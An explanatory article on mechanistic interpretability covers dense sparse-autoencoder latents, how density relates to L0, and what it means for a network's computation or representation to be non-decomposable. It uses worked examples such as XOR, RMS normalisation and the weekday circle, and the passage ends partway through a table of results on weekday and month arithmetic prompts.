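# Always-active variables and non-decomposable computation in neural networks

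## How networks are described by a few active parts, and what counts as dense

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain how a trained neural network computes its output. A common family of methods describes a network's internal state on each input as a short list of active parts from a very large catalogue. One part might stand for text in Arabic script and another for the Golden Gate Bridge, and most parts are inactive on most inputs. Some parts, however, are active on a tenth, or even half, of all inputs. Such a part may represent a quantity that always has a value, such as the current word's position in the text. It may also be a defect of the method, or a sign that some of the network's computation cannot be split into separate pieces.

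### Activation vectors and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the network holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. Transformers, the design behind current language models, keep one running activation vector per token from the first layer to the last, called the residual stream. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads the stream through a linear projection and adds its result back in, so what it adds stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it.

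Researchers treat directions as the network's variables because layers read and write in this way. Suppose one layer adds three times a unit vector d to the stream. A later layer can recover the number three by taking the dot product of the stream with d, as long as the other layers have written along directions perpendicular to d. The amount of the stream that lies along d then works like a variable in a computer program, which one line sets and another line uses. The individual entries of the list are not variables in this sense, because an engineer could rotate the whole residual stream, along with every weight matrix that reads from it or writes to it, and get a model that behaves exactly as before with different numbers in every entry.

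The space of vectors with n entries has only n mutually perpendicular directions, yet language models appear to represent far more than n things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation, based on very small networks trained to squeeze five features, meaning properties of the input, into two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly zero, it stored more of them along partly overlapping directions, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in its neighbours, but this does little harm if neighbours are seldom active together.

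*Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* (2023) separates two assumptions. The linear representation hypothesis is that an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions, and the sparsity hypothesis is that only a few features are active on any input. Either could fail without the other. For example, a quantity can lie along one direction and still have a value on every token. The toy models don't rule this out, but they suggest that such a quantity is hard to store efficiently because it constantly interferes with anything that shares its direction.

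### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

Knowing that features are directions does not tell anyone which directions they are. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a set of candidates from a large sample of activation vectors. Given an activation vector x, it computes

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder matrix E turns x into a longer list f, and the function σ sets most of its entries to zero and leaves none negative. The decoder matrix D turns f back into x̂, an approximate copy of x. The vectors b and c are fixed offsets. Each entry of f is a latent. The latent's row in E is the direction it reads, and its column in D is the direction it writes, so x̂ is simply c plus a weighted sum of the columns whose latents are active. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss small, on average over the sample:

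‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The squared distance measures the error in the copy. S(f) is a sparsity penalty that rises with the activity in f, and λ sets how much accuracy the SAE gives up to have fewer active latents.

The dictionary has many more latents than the vector it describes has dimensions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents on a layer with 512 neurons. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used up to 34 million latents for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. Early papers called the dictionary entries "features". Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, call them "latents" and keep "feature" for the concept that the language model is supposed to represent. The distinction matters especially for dense latents, because researchers dispute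 whether these latents correspond to any feature. SAEs remain in use, and Anthropic researchers still described them as a valuable tool in the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*.

SAE designs differ mainly in σ and S. The original design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and an L1 penalty, which adds up the values of all the latents. This penalty grows with the strength of the active latents as well as their number, so it pushes them below their accurate values, an effect called shrinkage. Later designs separate whether a latent is active from how strong it is. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent its own threshold and penalizes the number of active latents, regardless of their strength. A Gated SAE has a separate gate for each latent and keeps an L1 penalty in training.

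A transcoder has the same encoder-decoder structure as an SAE, but it takes the input of one of the network's MLP layers, which process each token on its own, and is trained to reproduce that layer's output (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*). Its latents therefore describe what the layer computes, while an SAE's latents describe what an activation vector contains.

### Density and L0

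The density of a latent is the share of tokens on which its value is nonzero, a definition that goes back to Bricken and colleagues. L0 is the average number of latents active per token. The invented example below shows both for five latents on a ten-token text.

| Latent | The | ferry | from | Oslo | was | late | , | so | we | walked | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: position in the text | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
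| B: content words | 0 | 1.4 | 0 | 1.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| C: cities | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D: punctuation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| E: travel | 0 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Number active | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | |

The bottom row adds up to 17, and 17 active latents over ten tokens give an L0 of 1.7. The densities in the last column also add up to 1.7. This always happens, because both calculations count the non-zero cells of the table and divide by the number of tokens. One goes column by column and the other row by row. Writing aᵢ(t) = 1 when latent i is active on token t, and 0 otherwise, for a sample of T tokens:

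L0 = (1/T) Σₜ Σᵢ aᵢ(t) = Σᵢ [(1/T) Σₜ aᵢ(t)] = Σᵢ densityᵢ

Each latent therefore adds its density to L0, so when L0 is fixed, a denser latent leaves fewer activations for the others. In the example, latent A is only one of the five latents but accounts for more than half of L0.

The table shows two limits of density as a measure. Density ignores how strongly a latent activates, so latent C can have the largest value in the table and one of the lowest densities. Density also describes the latent rather than the quantity it represents. For example, latent A is zero on "The", even though that token also has a position in the text.

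Real dictionaries are much sparser than this one. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs on Google's Gemma 3 models, most of them to an L0 between 10 and 150. With 131,072 latents and an L0 of 100, the average density is about 0.0008, or one token in 1,300. Researchers usually call a latent dense when it is active on more than 10% of tokens, the threshold used in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025). This cutoff is arbitrary, and a count of dense latents means little unless the threshold is stated.

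### How dense latents came to notice

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues found that the densities of latents in many of their SAEs fell into two clusters. In one example, latents in one cluster were each active on about one token in ten million, and those in the other on about one in 100,000. Almost none of the ultra-rare latents made sense, and the researchers judged them an artefact of training. Almost all the latents in the other cluster, which they named the "high density cluster", were interpretable.

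The opposite problem, latents that are active too often, appeared when researchers tried to fix shrinkage. In the February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Adam Jermyn and colleagues replaced the L1 penalty with one based on the tanh function, which levels off and so does not push strongly active latents to shrink. The new SAEs preserved more of the model's performance at a given L0, often by a wide margin, but their latents were much harder to interpret. The team traced this to a group of frequently active latents, the densest of them above 10%, which they could not eliminate despite considerable effort. The L1 penalty may have kept density down by penalising strong activations. If the simplest version of that explanation were right, a large enough tanh penalty should also have removed the dense latents, but it did not.

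Hoagy Cunningham and Tom Conerly then compared TopK and Gated SAEs with the standard design in the June 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. Both newer designs reconstructed their inputs more accurately at a given L0. The TopK run with K = 50 had 261 latents active on more than 1% of tokens, and the run with K = 20 had 54. The standard SAE, with an L0 of 38, had 13. The Gated SAE had only 8 at a similar L0, but it had far more latents than the standard one above 0.1% (4,998 against 360), so which design looked denser depended on the threshold. In a run with K = 100, dozens of latents were active on more than 10% of tokens and seemed largely uninterpretable. Cunningham and Conerly thought the dense latents looked pathological only at high L0, and they advised training sparser SAEs.

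A month later, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) introduced the JumpReLU design and measured latent densities on Google's Gemma 2 9B over 10,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. JumpReLU and TopK SAEs both had more latents active on more than 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These latents tended to be less interpretable than the rest, although interpretability improved in sparser SAEs. They never made up more than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents.

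Dense latents account for a larger share of activity than that percentage suggests. It allows for up to 78 of them, and since each is active on at least a tenth of tokens, 78 would add at least 7.8 to L0. In an SAE with an L0 of 100, less than a thousandth of the dictionary would then account for about 8% of all activity, or more if some of the densities are well above the threshold. Random sampling hides this almost completely. Human raters in the same study scored 405 randomly chosen latents, and the expected number of dense latents in a sample that size is at most 0.25. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind later pointed out that an average over uniformly sampled latents does not penalise an SAE for having frequent latents that nobody can interpret.

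Dense latents troubled researchers because superposition is supposed to work only when features are sparse. Sparsity also makes it possible to recover a long list of features from a shorter activation vector. SAEs are meant to find those sparse features, so a latent active on a third of all tokens looked like a failure to find one. Such a latent is also hard to study by the usual method of collecting the passages where a latent is active and looking for what they share. Brian Chen and Josh Batson, in the April 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, recalled that their team had often assumed dense activity was noise. They were also a little surprised to find interpretable dense latents in a dictionary of 30 million, since one might expect training to have broken them up into sparser ones.

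One response is to remove the frequent latents. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on them and eliminated every latent with a frequency above 10%. This could make the description better or worse, depending on what the latents were doing. A commenter on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a 2025 post that proposed a penalty of this kind, asked how anyone could know that the latents were not directions within a part of the activation space that is always in use. If they were, splitting them up might raise interpretability scores while making the description less faithful to the model. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had raised a related possibility in 2024, that a JumpReLU SAE without its frequent latents might lose much of its accuracy advantage over the Gated design. That would suggest that those latents carry information needed for an accurate reconstruction.

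A dense latent, such as one with a density of 30%, could have any of three explanations. It might track a quantity that has a value on every token. Sun and colleagues have since matched some dense latents to such quantities, including position in the text and the model's uncertainty about the next token. It might be a fault of the method, such as a noisy blend of several sparse features. The same researchers left more than half of the dense latents unexplained, and they suspect that some of these are such blends. Or it might be a trace of computation that no dictionary could split into separable parts. An analyst would keep and label a latent of the first kind and retrain the SAE to remove one of the second. In the third case, no retraining would produce a description with only a few active parts.

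## Being always active and being impossible to split are different properties

Evidence that a dense latent tracks a quantity with a value on every token is not evidence that the computation behind it cannot be split. Being always active is a property of a variable over the inputs that the model receives. To decide whether a computation splits into parts, an analyst has to examine the computation itself and choose what counts as a part.

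### When a variable is always active

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that gives a value to each input in some subset, and calls the feature active on that subset. In one of its examples, the feature maps number tokens to the numbers they stand for, so it has a value on "7" but not on "ferry". The feature is also active on "0", where its value is zero. The definition therefore distinguishes a value of zero from no value, which a latent's activation cannot do.

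The definition has a loophole, because an analyst can make any rare feature common by giving it a value on the remaining inputs. For example, the question "Is this token part of an Arabic text?" has an answer on every token, though the answer is nearly always no. The economist Herbert Simon observed in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that a description can be very short if its language lets absent things go unmentioned. An SAE describes a token this way, by leaving out the inactive latents. The test is therefore whether a variable has a default value that a description can leave out.

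This gives an exact definition. For a variable V and a distribution of inputs, let P(V = v) be the share of inputs on which V has the value v. The variable's own density is the share of inputs on which it differs from its most common value:

density(V) = 1 − maxᵥ P(V = v)

"No value" counts as a possible value, and if V is continuous, the analyst treats values as equal when they differ too little to matter. V is always active on that distribution if its density is close to 1. In texts of 1,024 tokens, every position is equally common, so position has a density of 1 − 1/1,024, or about 0.999. If one token in 1,000 belongs to an Arabic text, the Arabic variable has a density of 0.001. A quantity with the same value on every input has a density of zero, which is appropriate because an SAE can store it once in the fixed offset c.

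A variable can be always active on one set of inputs and rarely active on another. The day of the week seldom comes up in ordinary web text, but it has a value in every item of a test that asks only questions like "Which day comes two days after Friday?" A claim that a variable is always active is therefore incomplete unless the inputs are specified.

### When a computation does not split

To say exactly what it means for a computation to split, an analyst has to state a vocabulary. The vocabulary lists the functions that count as parts and the rules that may combine their results, and it limits the number of parts or the total length of the description. A function f is decomposable relative to that vocabulary if some allowed parts p₁, …, pₖ and some allowed rule C satisfy

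f(x) ≈ C(p₁(x), …, pₖ(x))

for every input x of interest, to a stated accuracy. If no choice within the limit does so, f is non-decomposable relative to the vocabulary. The list of parts must not contain f itself, or f would qualify trivially.

This definition does not involve how often the model uses f, and an always-active variable is defined without reference to parts, so each property can occur with or without the other. The table below gives an example of each combination, using a strict vocabulary in which every part depends on a single variable and parts can only be combined by addition.

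| | One such part, or a sum of them, is enough | No sum of such parts is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Matters on few tokens | Completing an emoticon after a colon | Adding days of the week |
| Matters on nearly every token | Token position | RMS normalisation, which rescales the whole activation vector |

The emoticon example comes from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), which writes the weights of a small language model as a sum of simple pieces. Few of these pieces matter on any one input. One piece matters on the opening characters of emoticons, and when the researchers changed the direction this piece writes, the model began to complete emoticons with the letter "o". Editing one part and leaving the rest alone is a practical meaning of separability, although conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects than this edit. The researchers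 chose this favourable example because the model seemed to have only a few pieces devoted to emoticons.

Adding days of the week is also rare in ordinary text, but it does not split into a sum. Engels and colleagues found that two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, can do this kind of arithmetic. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday. Moving one day forward raises the answer by 1 if the starting day is Monday and lowers it by 6 if the starting day is Sunday, so no fixed contribution for "one day later" is right for both. (The same researchers' notion of an irreducible feature is relative to a vocabulary too, since it allows only rotations and shifts.)

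Every token has a position, which Sun and colleagues matched to some dense latents. Position is a single number that later layers can use without any other information. Many language models also apply RMS normalisation to every token, but each of its outputs depends on all of its inputs.

Researchers have practical reasons to connect the two properties. Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, or at least not to the same degree. Otherwise, they argue, the network would not be modular, and nobody could decompose it into separable units. The assumption suits their method, which finds pieces by checking which ones the network can do without on a given input. But the argument would be too strong as a general claim about networks. A network that computes 3a + 2b, with a and b varying on every input, always uses both terms, yet someone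 could change the 3 without affecting the 2b. A method that relies on rare use might still have trouble telling the two terms apart.

### Testing whether two inputs contribute separately

For two inputs that are each either 0 or 1, one line of arithmetic shows whether a function splits into a sum:

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 0

The difference f(1,1) − f(1,0) is the effect of switching on the second input when the first is on. The difference f(0,1) − f(0,0) is the effect of switching it on when the first is off. The test gives zero when these effects are equal. If f(a,b) = g(a) + h(b), both of them are h(1) − h(0), so every sum passes. The reverse also holds, because when the test gives zero,

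f(a,b) = f(a,0) + [f(0,b) − f(0,0)]

where the first term depends only on a and the bracket only on b. If the inputs can take more than two values, the equation has to hold for every pair of values of a combined with every pair of values of b.

| Function | f(0,0) | f(0,1) | f(1,0) | f(1,1) | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a + 2b | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
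| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| a XOR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1, fails by the widest margin. No sum of an a-part and a b-part can reproduce it. Two ReLU neurons can, however:

XOR(a,b) = ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1)

With both inputs off, both neurons give 0. With one input on, the formula gives 1 − 0 = 1, and with both on it gives 2 − 2 = 0. XOR therefore splits into two parts if a part may read a sum, and a ReLU neuron that reads a sum is about as simple as a part of a neural network can be. XOR is non-decomposable only if every part must read a single input. The neuron that subtracts 1 is active only when both inputs are on. If a and b are independent and each is on for 1% of tokens, that happens on one token in 10,000, so an interaction can be far rarer than the inputs involved.

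A function can have many inputs that interact in this way and still have a short description. Parity, an introductory example in University of Waterloo's *Boolean Circuits*, is whether a list of bits contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any bit changes the answer, and the direction of the change depends on all the others. A chain of 19 XORs computes the parity of 20 bits. Each XOR takes three gates ("a and not b", "b and not a", and an OR to join them), so 57 gates are enough.

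Sometimes a change of scale removes an interaction. Suppose we multiply two numbers, and one goes from 2 to 4 while the other goes from 3 to 5. The test gives 20 − 12 − 10 + 6 = 4, so the product is not a sum of separate contributions from the two numbers. If we take logarithms of the products, the test gives log 20 − log 12 − log 10 + log 6 = log(120/120) = 0, because the log of a product is the sum of the logs. This works only for positive numbers.

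Whether two clues interact in a language model's prediction can depend on the scale used to measure their effects. Suppose the next word is "Oslo" with a probability of 10%, that either of two clues in the text raises this to 25%, and that both together raise it to 50%. On the probability scale, the test gives 0.50 − 0.25 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.10, so the clues seem to interact. As odds, the probabilities are 1 to 9, 1 to 3 and 1 to 1. Each clue triples the odds whether or not the other is present, so the test gives zero on the log-odds scale. Language models add up contributions on a logarithmic scale before converting the result to probabilities, so two researchers using different scales could disagree about whether the clues interact in the same model. A claim that a computation "cannot be split" therefore has no definite meaning unless it comes with a stated scale.

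### A function that resists every vocabulary

There are also functions with no short description. A function that takes 20 bits and returns one bit can be written as a table with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 rows, one for each possible input. If the answer in each row is chosen by a coin toss, listing the answers takes 1,048,576 bits, and almost certainly no description is much shorter.

The proof requires only counting, which Claude Shannon applied to electrical circuits in *The Synthesis of Two Terminal Switching Circuits* (1949). There are 2^1,048,576 possible tables. Whatever parts and rules a vocabulary contains, each description in it can stand for only one table, and there are fewer than 2^1,048,576 descriptions with under 1,048,576 bits. Some tables therefore have no shorter description. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* extends the count to show that fewer than one in 2ᶜ tables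 has a description more than c bits shorter. With c = 10, fewer than one table in 1,000 has a description that is more than 10 bits shorter than the full 1,048,576. The argument assumes only that the analyst chose the vocabulary before seeing the table.

Counting gates instead of bits leads to the same conclusion. In lecture notes on Shannon's theorem, Beame and Sabharwal (2004) state that most functions of n bits need roughly 2ⁿ/n gates. They also give Oleg Lupanov's 1965 result that no function needs many more. For 20 bits, 2ⁿ/n is about 52,000 gates, compared with 57 for parity.

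On any single input, though, the random table is extremely sparse. The University of Waterloo's notes build a circuit for an arbitrary table by giving each row with the answer 1 its own AND gate, which responds only to that row's input. If every row had such a gate, L0 would be exactly 1, and each gate would have a density of about one in a million if all inputs were equally common. Token position, by contrast, has a value on every token, but one short rule (add one to the previous position) covers all of them. The number of active parts per input is therefore a poor guide to the length of the whole explanation. A vocabulary also needs a limit on length, because without one, every function with finitely many inputs would count as decomposable, with one part per input as in the row-by-row circuit.

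Bushnaq and colleagues describe how a decomposition of a real network could go wrong in this way. Someone could invent a separate set of weights for each text in the training data, chosen to give the network's output on that text, and declare that only this piece matters there. One more piece would make up the difference between the sum of these pieces and the network's actual weights. This decomposition uses one piece per input and reproduces every output on the training data, but it is worthless because it is a lookup table that someone could build without examining the network's internals. The researchers rule it out by requiring that the output stay nearly the same when they remove any combination of the supposedly unimportant pieces, not only when they remove all of them. The invented pieces would fail this test, since leaving some of the other texts' pieces in place would disturb the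 output.

### RMS normalisation and near-decomposability

RMS normalisation is harder to classify. It divides every entry of an activation vector by the typical size of the entries, which keeps the numbers that enter the next layer within a steady range. For a vector with n entries, it computes

s = √((x₁² + … + xₙ²)/n)

yᵢ = xᵢ/s

Real models also multiply each output by a learned constant, which makes no difference here. For the input (3, 0), the scale s is √(9/2) = 2.12, and the first output is 3/2.12 = 1.41. For (3, 4), s is √(25/2) = 3.54, and the first output is 0.85. The first input stayed at 3, but the first output fell by 40% because the second input changed.

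The additivity test confirms the interaction. If the first input is 1 instead of 3, the first output is 1.41 when the second input is 0 and 0.34 when it is 4. The test then gives 0.85 − 1.41 − 0.34 + 1.41 = 0.51. The same calculation with natural logs gives 0.91, so taking logs does not remove this interaction, although it did for multiplication. By these tests, every entry interacts with every other on every token.

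The entries interact only through the single number s. If s stays at 3.54, the first output is x₁/3.54 whatever the second input is. With three entries, the inputs (3, 4, 0), (3, 0, 4) and (3, −4, 0) all have the same s, and all give a first output of 1.04. Apart from x₁ itself, the first output depends only on how large the other entries are as a group. With a vocabulary that allows one shared scale, RMS normalisation therefore splits into a step that computes s, followed by n separate divisions. The scale is itself a simple always-active variable. Bushnaq and colleagues similarly describe these steps in their own model as non-linear but not very expressive, and hope to understand their role without much trouble.

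Simon called systems of roughly this kind *nearly decomposable*. The interactions between their subsystems are weak but not negligible, so each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others over short periods and depends on them "in only an aggregate way" over long ones. Simon's example is a building that exchanges no heat with the outside. Good but imperfect insulation separates its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within each room even out in a few hours, while the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the building's temperatures, because what happens in one room depends only on the average temperature of the others.

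RMS normalisation has the aggregate dependence, with s corresponding to the thermometer, but it has no slow and fast periods. Whether its interactions are also weak depends on the vector. If a vector has 1,000 entries that all equal 1, raising one of them to 2 shrinks every other output by only 0.15%, but raising it to 100 shrinks the others by 70%. Simon made the definition a matter of degree by setting a small number, epsilon, as the upper limit on interactions between subsystems. If that limit were 1%, the effect of the first change would be within it, but the effect of the second would not.

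One of Simon's qualifications is directly relevant to always-active variables. He considered an economy nearly decomposable because most prices depend on a few other prices and a few aggregates, such as the average price level. Consumption is an exception because it has strong links to most other parts of the economy. Simon modified the description slightly to give consumption a special role, and did not conclude that the economy is impossible to decompose.

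Bushnaq and colleagues found a similar pattern when they estimated how strongly pairs of weight pieces interact in their language model's MLP layers. In the first of these layers, most interactions were much weaker than a piece's interaction with itself. Many of the strong ones were either between pieces of the same larger component or between a small set of pieces and nearly all the others. The researchers expect pieces that are nearly always active to interact with almost everything, but think studying them is feasible if there are only a few. Their measure is crude because it records only whether two pieces feed the same neurons at the same time, not whether the interaction changes the model's output. They also found more interactions in the second layer, which may mean that the decomposition of that layer is faulty.

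### Whether relativity makes the idea empty

XOR can be split under one vocabulary but not under another, and multiplication can be split after a change of scale. A sceptic could conclude that "non-decomposable" describes the analyst's choices rather than the network.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a theorem that seems to support the sceptic. They study a common test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The analyst chooses an *alignment map*, an invertible function that rewrites the activation vector so that certain entries hold the algorithm's variables. The analyst then copies those entries from a run on one input into a run on another and checks whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. According to the theorem, if the map may be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches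 every network that solves it, under fairly mild assumptions. One assumption is that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input. An unrestricted map can use that information to carry out the algorithm itself, so a successful match shows little about the network.

Their experiments go further than the theorem because they include networks that cannot do the task. The researchers used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right continuation is "Juana". The algorithm had a single inner variable, which recorded the order of the names. With a flexible map, the researchers matched this algorithm perfectly to untrained language models with random weights.

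The results for linear maps suggest the opposite. When the researchers allowed only rotations and reflections of the activation vector, the match was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and it improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance on the task. This result depends on the vocabulary, but it isn't arbitrary, because it distinguishes networks that can do the task from networks that can't. That dependence is a reason to fix the vocabulary in advance and keep it limited.

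Whether a network's variables appear separable can depend on the kind of map an analyst uses to look for them. In a small network that Sutter and colleagues trained to compare pairs of inputs, linear maps matched the expected algorithm much less well in the third layer than in earlier ones, while flexible maps matched it almost perfectly in every layer. An analyst who used only linear maps might conclude that the third layer had mixed its variables together, when it may have kept them separate in a form that linear maps cannot recover. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's power against its accuracy once researchers allow nonlinear maps.

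Description length offers a partial answer because it can include the length of the vocabulary as well as that of the description. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* explains the central result, the invariance theorem. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest programs that produce the same data differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the data. A program in one language can begin with an interpreter for the other, so the constant only has to cover the interpreter's length.

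*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) warns that anyone can build a language in which a chosen string has a short description. For example, a language could have a one-letter name for the random table on 20 bits. Its dictionary would then have to contain the table, so the saving disappears once the dictionary is included in the description's length.

The sceptic's objection is strong for small functions and weak for large ones. The full table for XOR has only four bits, far fewer than almost any interpreter, so the choice of vocabulary decides whether XOR is simple. For the random table, an interpreter of 10,000 bits would change the total by less than 1%. A whole language model is a very large function, but researchers usually study one small mechanism at a time, and there the choice of vocabulary can determine the result.

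It is also hard to show that a computation does not split. As *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) explains, no program can compute the length of the shortest description for every string, although compression programs can approximate it. A failed search for a short decomposition therefore proves very little about whether one exists. Circuit theory has a similar difficulty. Counting shows that almost all functions need enormous circuits, but University of Waterloo's notes remark that nobody had been able to identify a specific function that does. Likewise, if an SAE keeps producing dense latents after many attempts at retraining, this is evidence about what SAEs can express, but it does not rule out a short description in some other vocabulary.

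The opposite bias is also possible. Simon suggested that people might largely fail to observe or understand complex systems that are not nearly decomposable. He did not decide whether people understand the world because it is nearly decomposable, or whether it only appears that way because they miss the rest. Researchers who judge a method by how many interpretable parts it finds could likewise conclude that a neural network is decomposable because they missed the computation that isn't.

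Nobody has a general measure of how simple a part of a neural network is. Bushnaq and colleagues call this an open problem. As a substitute, they restrict each part to a simple mathematical form and penalize parts for how often they matter. Frequency is an imperfect proxy for complexity, since a part that tracked position would incur a large penalty even though its job is very simple, while a part that stored one row of a random table would incur almost none.

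## When a representation needs more than one dimension

There is a more exact test for whether a representation splits into parts than for whether a computation does. Engels and colleagues examine the numbers that a language model stores about one thing, such as the day of the week, and check whether they amount to several smaller features side by side. Their test uses only the distribution of those numbers across tokens, not what the model later does with them.

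### When a feature counts as irreducible

Suppose a model stores the day of the week as a point in a plane, with Monday to Sunday spaced evenly around a circle. Each point has two coordinates, and an analyst could call them two one-dimensional features. That would help only if each coordinate made sense without the other. The axes of the plane are arbitrary, so the analyst may rotate and shift it first:

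Rf + c = (a, b)

Here f is the feature's value, R is a rotation or reflection, c is a shift, and a and b are the two groups of coordinates that result. Engels and colleagues call f *reducible* if some choice of R and c makes the distribution of a and b meet at least one of these conditions, counting only tokens on which the feature is active:

- **Separable:** p(a, b) = p(a)p(b), which means that a and b are statistically independent.
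- **Mixture:** p(a, b) = w·p(a)δ(b) + (1 − w)·q(a, b), with w between 0 and 1. The symbol δ(b) means that b is exactly zero, which happens on a share w of the tokens. The points on those tokens must not overlap with the points on the rest.

If no rotation and shift achieves either, f is *irreducible*.

Separability is meant to identify features that occur together but are independent of each other. Engels and colleagues give the example of latitude and longitude. Every place has both, but the paper treats them as independent. This is an idealisation, because knowing the latitude can narrow down the longitude. On the mainland of the United States, for example, a latitude of 26° leaves only southern Florida and the southern tip of Texas. The mixture condition is for features that never occur together. If a model has a separate direction for each breed of dog, the poodle coordinate is zero whenever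 the text is about a beagle.

A full circle meets neither condition. On a circle of radius 1, a² + b² = 1, so b is 0 when a is 1, and 1 or −1 when a is 0. The coordinates are therefore dependent, and they stay dependent under rotation because a rotated circle is the same circle. The circle isn't a mixture either, because a straight line crosses it at no more than two points, and a negligible share of the tokens lie at those points.

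Seven exact points are a different matter. A line through two of them contains two sevenths of the tokens, so on a literal reading the mixture condition makes a perfect weekday heptagon reducible. Real activations are scattered and seldom meet either condition exactly, and Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no definition with two measures of degree. The *separability index* is

S(f) = min I(a; b)

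where I is the mutual information, the number of bits that knowing a reveals about b, and the minimum is over all rotations. An index of zero means that some rotation makes the parts independent. The *ε-mixture index* is

M_ε(f) = max P(|v·f + c| < ε√E[(v·f + c)²])

where the maximum is over all directions v and offsets c. For a feature in a plane, this is the largest share of points that fit into a thin band around some straight line. The number ε sets the width of the band relative to the points' typical distance from the line. An irreducible feature should have a high S and a low M.

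For seven equally common points on a perfect circle, S is 1.95 bits, and M is 2/7 (29%) when ε is 0.1. In an artificial feature that Engels and colleagues judged likely to be a mixture, 64% of the points were in the band. They set no cutoff for either index and acknowledge that the resulting degree of reducibility may be subjective.

### The search for irreducible features

Each SAE latent writes along one direction, so no single latent can represent a whole circle. Two latents could cover the plane containing the circle, but both would have to be active on every point. When Engels and colleagues trained an SAE with ten latents on an artificial circle, the latents' directions were spread around the circle, and only some latents were active at each point. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) reports that a circle can take up dozens of latents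 before the training loss levels off. Latents for neighbouring parts of the circle write along similar directions, so a cluster of latents with similar directions may together represent one multi-dimensional feature.

Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from one layer of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activation vectors from its latents alone and found the directions in which the rebuilt vectors varied most. They then measured both indices in planes formed by pairs of these directions, averaged each index across the planes, and ranked the clusters by S × (1 − M).

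The researchers had already inspected about 500 clusters by eye and found three circles, for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000, so the indices agree fairly well with human judgement. But the ranking depends on how the indices are combined. Under another scoring rule, the same clusters ranked 8th, 105th and 12th.

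In Mistral 7B, a larger model, Engels and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 clusters from one layer and again found circles for days and months. Some other words had sensible places on these circles, such as "winter" between December and January. But no other cluster was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible. They did not know whether such features are rare, whether most need more than two dimensions, or whether their clustering missed them.

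Later work makes the last explanation more likely. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of grouping latents in Llama 3.1 8B for three known concepts: colours, days and temperature. Grouping latents by the similarity of their directions, as Engels and colleagues had done, failed to recover the groups. Grouping them by how often they are active together worked much better, since latents for different parts of a circle may point in different directions. The comparison used only three latents per concept, but the same approach also found a structure that nobody had been looking for, which tracks how uncertain a scientific measurement is.

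### What models do with the weekday circle

A circle in a plot could be a by-product that the model never uses. To check, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering seven starting days and seven durations, and 144 similar prompts about months.

| Model | Weekday prompts correct (of 49) | Month prompts correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
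| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
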